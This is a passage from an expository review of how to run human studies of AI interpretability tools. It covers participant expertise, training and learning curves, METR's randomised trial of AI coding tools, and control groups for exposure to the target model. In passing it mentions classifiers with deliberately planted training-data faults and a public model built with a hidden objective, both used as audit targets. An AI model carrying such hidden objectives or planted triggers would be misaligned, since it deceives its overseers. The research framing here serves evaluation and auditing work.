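An invented example shows why this doesn't settle who gains more. Suppose the computer's guess is right half of the time. A novice who always follows it scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points per question on average. An expert who accepts every right guess and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, leaving those questions unanswered, scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.5. The expert makes better use of the same suggestions. But if the expert would have scored 4 alone and the novice 0, the computer adds 0.5 points to the expert's score and 2.5 to the novice's. If the computer is right only a quarter of the time, the novice who always follows it loses 1.25 points per question,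 while the expert still scores 1.75.

Whether novices or experts benefit more depends partly on the quality of the tool's output. Novices can gain the most from a tool that is nearly always right, but they can also be harmed the most by one that often sounds convincing when it is wrong. A study that uses only cases where the tool works well will overstate how much it helps novices. The Quizbowl groups also differed in motivation as well as knowledge, since the enthusiasts loved the game and the online workers may mainly have wanted to finish the job.

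### Ratings and individual differences

Some researchers compare how people rate a tool instead of how well they perform with it. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, recruited 86 people to evaluate four prototype systems that built machine learning models automatically. Some participants were data scientists, and others were experts in subjects such as botany or counter-terrorism. They took tests of numeracy and of the tendency to override a wrong first intuition, rated their own data science expertise and completed a personality questionnaire. They then rated a system on dozens of statements, such as whether its results made sense to them.

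People who did well on the numeracy and intuition tests found the output easier to understand. People who already used formal methods of analysis at work felt more able to discover new things with the systems. Neither subject expertise nor the factor that included self-rated data science expertise remained a predictor of any of the four kinds of rating. Self-rated expertise was associated with self-rated numeracy but not with the numeracy tests, so it may have measured confidence more than skill.

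These findings are only suggestive. Only 43 of the 86 people completed a test of a system, and 38 of those 43 had also finished the questionnaire. If people who struggled were more likely to give up, the remaining novices would be unusually capable, and differences between novices and experts would look smaller than they are. Gleaves and colleagues say their sample was too small to test several interactions as planned. They also caution that people who felt better supported by the systems didn't necessarily reach meaningful insights.

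### Recent studies with four to eight experts

Few neural network experts can spare two hours for a study, so many studies of debugging tools recruit very few of them. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) tested a visual debugging system with four people, three of whom specialised in deep learning. All four reached the goals of the first two tasks. The least experienced was the fastest, taking 22 minutes while the others took 30, 36 and 40, but he analysed the models less deeply. If the researchers had recorded only time and success, he would have looked like the best analyst. Two of the specialists had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the system's requirements, so it may have suited them unusually well.

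In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) recruited eight machine learning researchers and engineers whose experience with explanation methods ranged from none to extensive. The target models matched images with text and had known faults. One model let words written on an image override what the image showed, and another shifted its predictions towards lower-status jobs when a woman replaced a man in the picture. Participants first saw which internal components had influenced a prediction. They could then use sliders to weaken or strengthen each component, a technique called *activation steering*, and see how the prediction changed.

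All eight participants corrected the predictions for both faults. One of them fixed the first model's prediction on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the responsible component. Labarta and colleagues call the perfect success rate a ceiling effect and note that both faults were easy to see. One participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out" without the tool. This is a reasonable request, because a tool adds little to an expert's result if the expert can already guess the answer from the picture.

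The study also shows that people with expertise in machine learning can still misunderstand a tool. The sliders multiplied a component's activation, so the lowest setting removed it and the highest doubled it. Only one participant understood this. Others thought the sliders adjusted the model's weights or retrained it. The misunderstanding did no visible harm on two easy tasks, but someone who thinks they have retrained a model might wrongly expect the correction to apply to other images.

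Studies with only four or eight participants are much better at finding problems than at estimating success rates. If all eight participants succeed, the true success rate among similar people could still be as low as about 69%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If all four succeed, it could be as low as 47%. But a difficulty that affects 30% of users has a 94% chance of appearing at least once among eight people and a 76% chance among four. Eight experts are therefore enough to discover that a slider is confusing, but too few to determine whether experts gain more from it than novices do.

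### Whom to recruit

Some researchers argue that a study should recruit the tool's intended users, even if there are only a few of them. Their knowledge determines what they notice, which questions they ask and when they distrust the output, so results from other people may not apply to them. But an estimate from eight people is often too imprecise to support any decision. Lay participants are cheap enough to recruit by the hundred, and a large study can compare several tools or detect a modest effect.

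Software engineering researchers have had a similar debate for decades about whether students can stand in for professional programmers in experiments. Defenders of the practice say that students are available in large numbers and have similar training to one another, which reduces noise. They add that many students will be professionals within a year or two, and that if the method under test is new, professionals are beginners at it too.

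Critics reply that professionals, even when a method is new to them, have worked on large programs, know which shortcuts cause trouble later, and have routines that the method must improve on. A method that helps students may only teach them something professionals already do. Defenders answer that professionals vary widely too, and that a dozen volunteers from one company may represent the profession no better than a class of students does.

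Seven of the eight practitioners in the steering study had never used the technique, so they were beginners with the tool, as most students would be. But they also had professional experience with models, which most students lack. Results from students may also rank two tools in the wrong order for experts. The order will be right if novices and experts gain similar amounts from each tool, or if their gains differ in the same way for both tools. In the example at the start of this section, novices would do better with the plain-language descriptions by 20 points, but experts would do better with the diagram by 13.

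The invented study allows a rough comparison between testing a few experts and testing many novices. Suppose a company wants to know how many more faults its experienced debuggers find with the saliency tool, and the true answer is 3. A study of eight such debuggers gives an estimate centred on 3, with a typical error of about 1.8 faults. A study of 200 novices has a standard error of only 0.35, but its estimate is centred on 1, so it is typically off by about 2, which is slightly worse than the small study. If the tool helped novices find 2 more faults instead of 1, the large study would typically be off by only about 1.1 and would be clearly better.

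The choice depends on how much the gain from the tool differs between novices and experienced debuggers, and the break-even difference is about 1.7 faults. Neither study measures this difference. A company with no idea how large it is has the most reason to recruit its own debuggers if the tool's output is hard to read or often wrong, because experience is then likely to change the tool's value most.

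Researchers can also choose a task on which lay people are experts. Almost everyone can read Arabic numerals, so almost everyone knows enough about the subject to judge a model that classifies them, much as a radiologist can judge a model that reads scans. A large online study with such a task is a better guide to how radiologists would use a tool than one with unfamiliar numerals. However, the task doesn't reproduce a radiologist's caution about a serious mistake, and most online participants will lack machine learning knowledge. For a tool that requires such knowledge, like the dense diagram, there is no easy substitute for people who have it.

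## Training time and familiarity with the tool

People get better at most tasks with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. A study that tests analysts after a ten-minute video measures a tool's value when they have just started learning it, and the same analysts might get a very different result a month later. In the invented study, replacing the video with an afternoon of practice raised the tool's value to experienced debuggers from −1 fault to +3.

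### The power law of practice

A *learning curve* shows how performance changes with practice. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Newell and Rosenbloom argued that learning curves have the same mathematical form for skills as different as making cigars and reading inverted text. If $T$ is the time a person takes on the $n$th task, then

$$T = a\,n^{-b},$$

where $a$ is the time on the first task and $b$ measures how quickly the person improves. Each doubling of practice multiplies the time by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.4$, an analyst takes 24% less time on the second task than on the first, and 24% less again on the fourth. With $b = 0.1$, each doubling saves only 7%.

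Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort disputed this law in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They argued that the evidence for it came from averaged data, and found that an exponential curve fitted individual learners better. On an exponential curve, each completed task shrinks the gap between a person's current time and their best possible time by the same percentage.

Averaging analysts' times can hide how each one learns. Suppose two analysts both start 40 minutes above their best time. With each task, one cuts the remaining excess by half and the other cuts it by 5%. Their average excess falls by 28% after the first task, but by only about 5% per task once the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average improvement therefore slows down as it would under a power law, although each analyst improves by a constant percentage.

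If individual learning curves are exponential, analysts practically stop improving after enough tasks. An analyst who starts 40 minutes above their best time and closes 20% of the remaining gap with each task is about 4 minutes above it after ten tasks and half a minute after twenty. Researchers could therefore train people until their times stop falling. If the curves follow a power law, analysts never quite stop improving, so a tool that looks worse at the end of a study might turn out better with more practice.

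Both laws describe speed on repeated, similar tasks. Debugging tasks vary more. Analysts can also get faster by being less careful, so researchers need to track accuracy as well as time.

### How practice can reverse the ranking of two tools

Suppose tool A highlights words in a message and tool B displays the model's internal states. Suppose also that an analyst's $n$th task takes $30n^{-0.1}$ minutes with tool A and $60n^{-0.4}$ minutes with tool B.

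| Task | Tool A (minutes) | Tool B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 2nd | 28.0 | 45.5 |
| 5th | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| 10th | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| 20th | 22.2 | 18.1 |
| 50th | 20.3 | 12.5 |

The times are equal when $n^{0.3} = 2$, which gives $n \approx 10.1$. Tool A is faster for the first ten tasks, and tool B is faster after that. A study with three tasks per analyst would find A much faster, and a study of people who had already done fifty tasks would find the opposite.

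B takes longer to make up for its slow start, and its total working time falls below A's only after 31 tasks, or about 12 hours of work. An outside auditor with five models to check should choose A, but a team that debugs models every week should probably choose B.

Researchers can't reliably predict the reversal from a short study. With tool B, the first three tasks take 60, 45.5 and 38.7 minutes. An exponential curve also fits these three times exactly, and it levels off at about 33 minutes. Tool A takes only 27 minutes by the third task, so on that curve B would never be as fast as A.

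### Years of practice against minutes

Most studies compare a tool that is new to the analysts with methods they have used for years. A machine learning engineer may have written thousands of prompts and compared thousands of predictions, but spent only a few minutes on a tutorial for the new tool.

Under a power law of practice with $b = 0.4$, someone who has already done 2,000 debugging tasks takes only about 0.4% less time per task after 20 more. A beginner with tool B takes 70% less time on the twentieth task than on the first. The score without the tool is therefore close to its long-run value, while the score with the tool may be far below its own.

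This imbalance is acceptable if the researchers want to know what happens when an organisation first adopts a tool, because its staff will have the same habits and lack of practice. It becomes a problem when they use the result to predict the tool's value to daily users. Short studies can also make a tool look better than it is, for instance when a facilitator is there to answer questions, as in the ELIA sessions.

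### Fixed training time or a fixed standard

Researchers can give everyone the same amount of training, or train each analyst until they reach a set standard, such as reading eight out of ten displays correctly.

A study that fixes training time at, say, an afternoon estimates how much the tool helps people with that much training. A tool that is hard to learn will score badly, which is the right result if real users will also get only an afternoon. But when a tool scores badly, the researchers may not be able to tell whether it gave no useful information or the analysts hadn't yet learned to read its output.

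Training participants to a set standard helps to separate these explanations, because the study then estimates the tool's effect for people who can operate it. The result leaves out the time and effort of learning the tool, so researchers should report how long participants took to reach the standard and how many never did.

Dropping participants who fail the training can make a useless tool look valuable. In the invented study, the ten novices in each group find 4 faults each without the tool and the ten experienced debuggers find 10 each, so the group averages 7. Suppose the tool has no effect, but five novices in the tool group fail the training and are dropped. The remaining fifteen average 8 faults, so the tool seems to help people find one more. Researchers can avoid this by keeping everyone in the analysis, or by training everyone first and then randomly assigning the tool among those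 who passed.

Training every participant also controls for any benefit the lessons have without the tool. In *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan ran randomised experiments in which people tried to spot fake reviews. Tutorials based on patterns in a machine learning model improved people's performance both with and without the model's help during the task. An interpretability tutorial might also help people who don't have the tool.

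The researchers must also decide what the standard should test. Someone may know how to operate the tool, or can explain the theory behind it, and still not know what to conclude from the output.

### What short training achieves with interpretability tools

The philosophy students in the workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues learned the logit lens from a tutorial that combined text with runnable code. They could run the tool but struggled to design experiments with it. Much of the session was spent on ideas that someone writing a tool tutorial might assume students already know. Ten of the thirteen students were at most slightly familiar with heat maps, the usual display for the logit lens. The students were also confused that a language model predicts the next word at every position in the text, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session. Choosing a prompt also took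 practice, because the logit lens works best when the next word is a single predictable one. One student who was studying rhyme had to rewrite a prompt because the model predicted a common word that didn't rhyme.

Some students ended the workshop less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. These students had been the most confident at the start, and they were making competent observations, so Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as the students judging their own knowledge more accurately. Researchers who measured the training's success by confidence would have counted the drop as a failure.

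Lincroft and colleagues later tested the first full version of PatchLens, their own interface, on ten philosophy students from another year. After a short introduction by an instructor, the students had two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine then completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75.

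Inexperience was only one reason for the low score. The students couldn't find their way around the interface without outside guidance, though more practice might have helped. Several had forgotten how the logit lens differs from activation patching, although the instructor had explained it. Two lost confidence in the tool after a bug produced misleading results for prompts that ended in a space.

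A revised version scored 59.1 in the main study, which compared PatchLens with another teaching tool. The participants were different and had no instructor, so the revisions may not explain the increase. About a fifth of PatchLens users said they struggled at first but found it easier as they went on. Sessions typically lasted less than an hour, including the questionnaires, so the study can't show how much further they would have improved.

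*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* describes a more thorough tutorial of about 40 minutes, which the researchers settled on after several rounds of testing. The paper introduced a tool that shows the *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly each feature of an input favours the model's prediction over the alternatives. The ten practitioners in the study rated their familiarity with this concept at 0.9 out of 7 on average. After the tutorial, they used the tool to investigate a model that sorted news articles into six categories.

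Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities, or how likely each category is before anyone looks at the article. On average, participants spent a third of the tutorial on this topic, and most still ignored prior probabilities or used them wrongly. They nevertheless answered the related questions in the main task correctly, possibly because the tool's display gave them the information in another form. If a standard had tested the concept directly, people who could use the tool well enough would have failed.

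Some participants confused negative evidence, which counts against a prediction, with a negative value of the feature itself, and two of them gave wrong answers in the main task as a result. A short exercise on reading negative bars would probably have prevented more errors than extra time on prior probabilities.

Participants who spent longer on the tutorial, including those with less machine learning experience, tended to give more accurate and thoughtful answers. The extra time may have helped, but participants chose how long to spend, and careful people might have done better after any tutorial. Randomly assigning a shorter or longer version would separate these explanations, but would need far more than ten people. The researchers would ideally have followed users as they gained expertise, but didn't have the resources.

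Even experts need longer than a typical study session to use some tools. An *attribution graph* maps how a language model's features influence one another as the model turns a prompt into an output. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a person a few hours to understand the circuits it found with this method, even for prompts of tens of words. If an experienced reader needs two hours for their hundredth graph and $b$ is 0.2, their first would have taken about five hours. An hour-long study of newcomers would then end before most of them had understood a single graph.

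### A randomised trial of AI coding tools

Studies of interpretability tools rarely follow analysts beyond one or two sessions, so the best-measured evidence on longer practice comes from software development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

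The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Users' own impressions are therefore a poor way to judge whether they have mastered a tool.

Lack of practice was an obvious possible cause. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them live training and occasional feedback, and checked that they could use Cursor to edit files, accept changes and return to an earlier version. The check set a fairly low standard, since a developer could pass it without knowing which tasks to give the AI.

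Becker and colleagues looked for learning effects. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown changed little when the researchers excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI. It also stayed roughly the same over developers' first 50 hours of Cursor use, including any use before the trial.

These checks are evidence against a large, quick learning effect, but they could miss a moderate one. Only seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before. Developers averaged 8.5 tasks each with AI, so leaving out the first eight probably removes most of the data. If the time a task takes with AI falls as a power law with hours of practice, an exponent of 0.11 would be enough to eliminate a 19% slowdown between the 10th and the 50th hour. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown in the whole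 trial, and the estimate for any one stage of practice is less certain.

In the original analysis, only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues suggested that long practice with Cursor might make developers faster. After publication, a second developer told them that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including him changes the estimate for this group from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. The trial therefore can't show whether heavy users benefit.

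Even a clear speedup among heavy users would be hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Practice with the tool would then increase its measured value by lowering $Y_0$, the score without it. The tutorials on fake reviews had the opposite effect, because they raised $Y_0$.

The developers also knew their projects very well, which may have left little for the AI to add. They slowed down more on the kinds of tasks in which they considered themselves experts. More practice with Cursor might not help much on such tasks.

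### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The negative numbers below mean that tasks took less time when the developers could use AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
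| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers had more practice by then, but also better AI tools, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of practice. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal of AI's effect. Their main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

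Those who did take part often withheld the tasks that would have shown the largest benefit from AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks that benefit most. In an invented example, developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so the average saving is 22%. If the developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks that benefit most, the measured saving is only 15%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks never enter the study.

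Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if they had to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short and the benefit of AI too small. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. It adds that the reluctance seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing people are probably the most active users. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the reluctance, but its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

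An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how large the distortion could be. Its author deliberately chose values that favoured a high speedup and got about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's overall results. The author doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because the task is fixed, participants can't choose what to submit, and habitual AI users have less reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot compares only the two models,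 so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

Interpretability researchers could avoid part of this problem by recruiting people before they come to depend on a tool. They could give a random half of the newcomers a month of access and training, then test everyone on the same faults. In the test, half of the trained group and half of the untrained group would use the tool, and the rest would work without it. The results would show how much a month's practice increases the tool's value and whether it changes how well people work without the tool.

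## Experience with the target model

Two engineers have the same training, debugging experience and practice with the saliency tool. One has answered complaints about the company's message classifier for six months, and the other has never seen it. The first engineer knows that the classifier often marks messages containing the word "today" as urgent and misjudges refund requests. This target familiarity applies to only one model. If the company switched to a classifier with different training data, she would lose most of her advantage but keep her debugging skill and knowledge of customers' messages.

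Knowledge of the subject can look like familiarity with the target model. If a classifier that flags urgent messages is right 90% of the time, someone who can tell which messages are urgent will predict 90% of its decisions without knowing anything about it. Researchers can separate the two by choosing cases so that the model is right on only half of them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this method. Someone who always predicts the correct label then scores 50%, and scoring higher requires some sense of where the model goes wrong.

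People can also predict a model well without understanding it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose idea of how an algorithm worked was completely right predicted 97.5% of its behaviour, but 8% of participants predicted at least 80% with an idea that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. A tool could likewise still help the first engineer, who may know that messages with "today" are classified as urgent but not whether the classifier responds to the word itself or to the deadlines that usually come with it.

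### Two opposite effects on tool value

An interpretability tool is less useful to analysts who already know what it would reveal about the target model. If a tool reveals six faults, a newcomer could learn about all six, but an analyst who already knows four of them can learn about at most two more.

Familiarity with the model can also raise a tool's value, because most tools produce leads that the analyst has to sort. Suppose the saliency tool highlights ten words as possible causes of errors. Three of them do cause errors, seven are harmless, and each takes ten minutes to check. Without the tool, neither engineer would find a new cause in an hour. With it, the newcomer has time to check six words at random and finds 1.8 causes on average. The engineer who knows the classifier recognises five of the harmless words as normal for it, checks the other five in 50 minutes and finds all three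 causes.

If she knew none of the causes beforehand, the tool adds 3 faults to her total and 1.8 to the newcomer's. Her gain falls to 2 if she already knew one cause, and to 1 if she knew two. The tool may help most in the early weeks, when an analyst can recognise ordinary behaviour but has found few faults. Familiarity can also mislead her if she is so used to a real fault that she dismisses it as normal.

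### An example with free prompting

Suppose analysts have to predict how a target language model will answer new questions. A random half of them first spend two hours prompting the model however they like. Half of each group then get an interpretability tool.

| Analysts | Without tool | With tool | Tool value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| After two hours of free prompting | 70% | 72% | +2 points |

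Free prompting reduces the tool's benefit from 15 percentage points to 2. The benefit also shrinks as a share of errors. The tool removes 30% of the newcomers' errors (from 50% to 35%), but only about 7% of the other analysts' errors (from 30% to 28%).

A study could easily overstate a tool's value if the tool group spent two hours exploring the target model while the control group started with no experience of it. The researchers would compare 72% with 50% and report that the tool adds 22 points, but that difference also includes the effect of prompting. Prompting alone gives 20 of those points, and the tool adds 2. If the tool is counted first, it gets 15 points and prompting gets 7.

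### Early studies of feedback and explanations

Researchers were already separating these influences by 2018, when target models were much simpler than today's. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) used a model that answered questions about images. The model had quirks that people could learn. For example, when asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the dominant colour of the whole picture.

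Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In the feedback conditions, they learned after each of the first 50 images what the model had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

Feedback raised accuracy from 63% to 76% on the first task and from 21% to 51% on the second. Workers without feedback also practiced on 50 images, so practice at the task can't explain these gains. Some of the improvement on the second task took little insight, since always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, but workers with feedback scored 20 points higher than that.

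Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Workers saw either the model's confidence in its top five answers or one of two kinds of heat map. This finding is less secure than the effect of feedback because there were only 20 workers on average for each combination of question and task, split among all the conditions. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that explanations did help people predict when a system of this kind would be wrong. But the improvement was on questions that the system got wrong, where explanations that simply made people more suspicious would have had the same effect.

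Hase and Bansal tested each participant before and after showing them explanations. The participants were 29 undergraduates, ten of whom took part twice, and the models classified film reviews or predicted people's income from a table of personal data. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. The first round provides a baseline, so what participants learned from the examples alone isn't counted as an effect of the explanations.

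Two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in at least one comparison. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, give or take 8.83. A method that showed a similar reference case raised accuracy by 9.53 points, give or take 8.55, when participants predicted the effect of editing an input. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would appear significant by chance.

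Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always worked without explanations first. By the second round, participants had had more practice and, in the test with 16 examples, were seeing the same material again. Hase and Bansal's results suggest that this had only a modest effect. The other four methods raised accuracy on the income data by only about 3 points on average, even though their participants also saw the material twice. Practice might therefore account for a few points of LIME's 11-point gain, but probably not most of it. A group that repeated the whole procedure without explanations would have shown how much practice alone raised accuracy.

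### Separate groups and a sham explanation

Colin and colleagues put each participant in only one condition. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones. Six groups also saw heat maps while studying, a different kind for each group. Nobody saw heat maps during the tests, so the scores measure what people had learned about the classifier.

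One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph, and another separated two families of leaves. The table shows accuracy after each session. For the first classifier, it includes only Grad-CAM, the most successful heat map.

| Classifier and condition | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, no explanations | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
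| Huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Leaves, no explanations | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Leaves, average of six heat maps | 81.0% | 84.9% | 83.1% |

With the leaves, the advantage of the heat maps shrank from 10.9 points to 8.1 and then 4.5, as it would if people gradually learned from examples what the maps had shown them at the start. Grad-CAM's advantage on huskies and wolves stayed near 20 points, perhaps because people don't think to look at the background, however many animals they see. Colin and colleagues didn't test these changes, and the decline with the leaves could be due to chance, since the score without explanations has a standard error of roughly 3 points with about 30 people per group and seven test images per session.

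An eighth group saw a sham explanation, a heat map that highlighted the eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier. This group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on huskies and wolves, and slightly better on leaves. This rules out the possibility that any heat map would help by making people pay more attention. On a third classifier, which often confused two species of fox, none of the heat maps improved people's predictions.

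### When everyone can query the model

The closest real study to the free-prompting example is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021). Its 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. All of them, including those given no explanations, could edit reviews and watch the prediction change. On average, each participant saw the model's output on about 225 different texts in 90 minutes.

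None of the explanations helped people predict the model better, and accuracy was only 53% to 61% in every group. Seeing many of a model's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee familiarity with it. These models relied on subtle patterns of wording that people found hard to notice.

The second task was to edit a review so that the prediction changed, again without explanations during the test. For the more complex of the two models, participants who had studied no explanations succeeded on 12.4% of reviews. Those who had studied highlighted words together with lists of the words most typical of each class succeeded on 31.6%. Highlights from two standard methods, LIME and integrated gradients, didn't improve test results, possibly because people could learn much the same thing by deleting a word and watching the prediction, whereas finding the most important words across thousands of reviews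 would take far longer than 90 minutes.

The highlights from integrated gradients did help while participants could see them. Participants changed the prediction on 23.6% of the training reviews, compared with 15.0% in the control group. A tool can thus help analysts during a task without teaching them anything lasting about the model. To distinguish these benefits, researchers need to test participants both with and without the tool.

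### Recent studies with language models

In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations always came second, so practice could account for even the small gain in accuracy.

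Researchers can also teach participants about the target model directly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 people were given descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at judging which questions it would get wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.20 among people without a graduate-level computer science background and 0.11 among those with one. The second group may already have known more about such models, but the sample was too small to be sure.

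All participants took the lesson and answered the same questions before and after it, so some of the gain might have come from thinking about the questions twice. Lessons about a model can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 0.50 to 0.08 on questions about machine learning and from 0.64 to 0.12 on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

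*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants and had two control conditions. In the first, the simulator (the language model that predicts the target model's outputs) saw a description of the task but none of the target's predictions. In the second, it also saw examples with the target's predictions, but no explanations. Comparing the two conditions shows the effect of exposure to the target. Adding explanations to the examples then shows what the explanations contribute beyond that exposure.

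Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets without seeing any of the target's predictions. The target was wrong on half the cases, so the simulators must have anticipated at least 40% of its errors, perhaps because they make similar mistakes. Explanations helped only a little, most clearly on a difficult task with easily confused labels such as anger and annoyance. *ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier automated benchmark, found that none of four explanation methods did better on average than a control without explanations.

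### Equal exposure for the control group

The control group should spend as long with the target model as the tool group does, including time spent on tutorials. If the tool group learns the tool by practising on the target for 40 minutes, the control group needs 40 minutes with the target too. Alternatively, researchers can teach the tool on a different model.

The control group also needs to see the target model's outputs. In the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the workers without feedback saw as many images as the others but learned little about the model because they never saw its answers. If real users can enter their own prompts, the control group should be able to as well, as in the experiment by Arora and colleagues.

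Researchers have to choose whether to equalise time or the number of examples. In an hour, an analyst might study 20 examples with a tool that takes three minutes to read, or 60 examples without it. Equal time is better for an organisation deciding how its staff should spend that hour, while equal numbers of examples are better for finding out whether explanations contain information that the examples don't. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same number of examples and let them read at their own pace, so people who read explanations may have spent longer thinking about the model.

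An equal-exposure control may underrate a tool whose main benefit is to save time. In the example above, newcomers with the tool reach 65% without any prompting. If two hours of prompting raises accuracy steadily from 50% to 70%, analysts without the tool need 90 minutes to reach the same level. The tool then saves 90 minutes, minus the time it takes to learn. To measure this, researchers can give several control groups different amounts of time with the target model and see which group matches the tool group's accuracy.

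Equal exposure also shows whether a planted fault is too easy to see. Idahl and colleagues describe a film-review classifier whose training data had the word "text" inserted at random into every positive review. People who read several of these ungrammatical sentences would probably spot the word without a tool. People using a tool might therefore outperform a control group that had never seen the data, but might lose most of that advantage once both groups had read the same reviews. To plant a less obvious fault, the researchers removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. The model learned to treat the word as positive, but each remaining review still reads normally.

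### Reused models and analysts who built them

Planting and checking faults takes work, so researchers often want to use the same target in several sessions. But analysts remember what they learned about it. In the free-prompting example, if someone has already spent two hours on the target with one tool, a second, equally good tool may add only 2 points instead of 15. For this reason, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each worker take part only once, which slowed data collection. Hase and Bansal tested ten people a second time, using a new dataset as well as a new explanation method. Studies with several sessions can also rotate the target models.

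Analysts may know about a target model even if they have never used it. For example, Anthropic's teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and anyone can now download a copy of that model and read what the objective was. Researchers who reuse a public model should ask participants what they already know about it.

People who planted the faults shouldn't be analysts, because they know the answers. They can also give answers away through the examples they choose to show analysts. But people who trained or maintained an ordinary model don't know all of its faults. They will often be the tool's users, so a study of what the tool offers them should include them.

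Mixing maintainers with newcomers can distort the tool value measured in a small study. Suppose 20 experienced debuggers take part in the invented study and four of them maintain the classifier. Each maintainer finds 17 faults without the tool and 18 with it, while each newcomer finds 10 without it and 13 with it. The true average tool value is 2.6 faults. If three of the four maintainers land in the tool group, that group averages 14.5 faults and the other averages 10.7, so the measured tool value is 3.8. With ten people randomly assigned to each group, the chance that at least three maintainers get the tool is 29%. The researchers can prevent this by assigning the tool separately among maintainers and newcomers and reporting a tool value for each.

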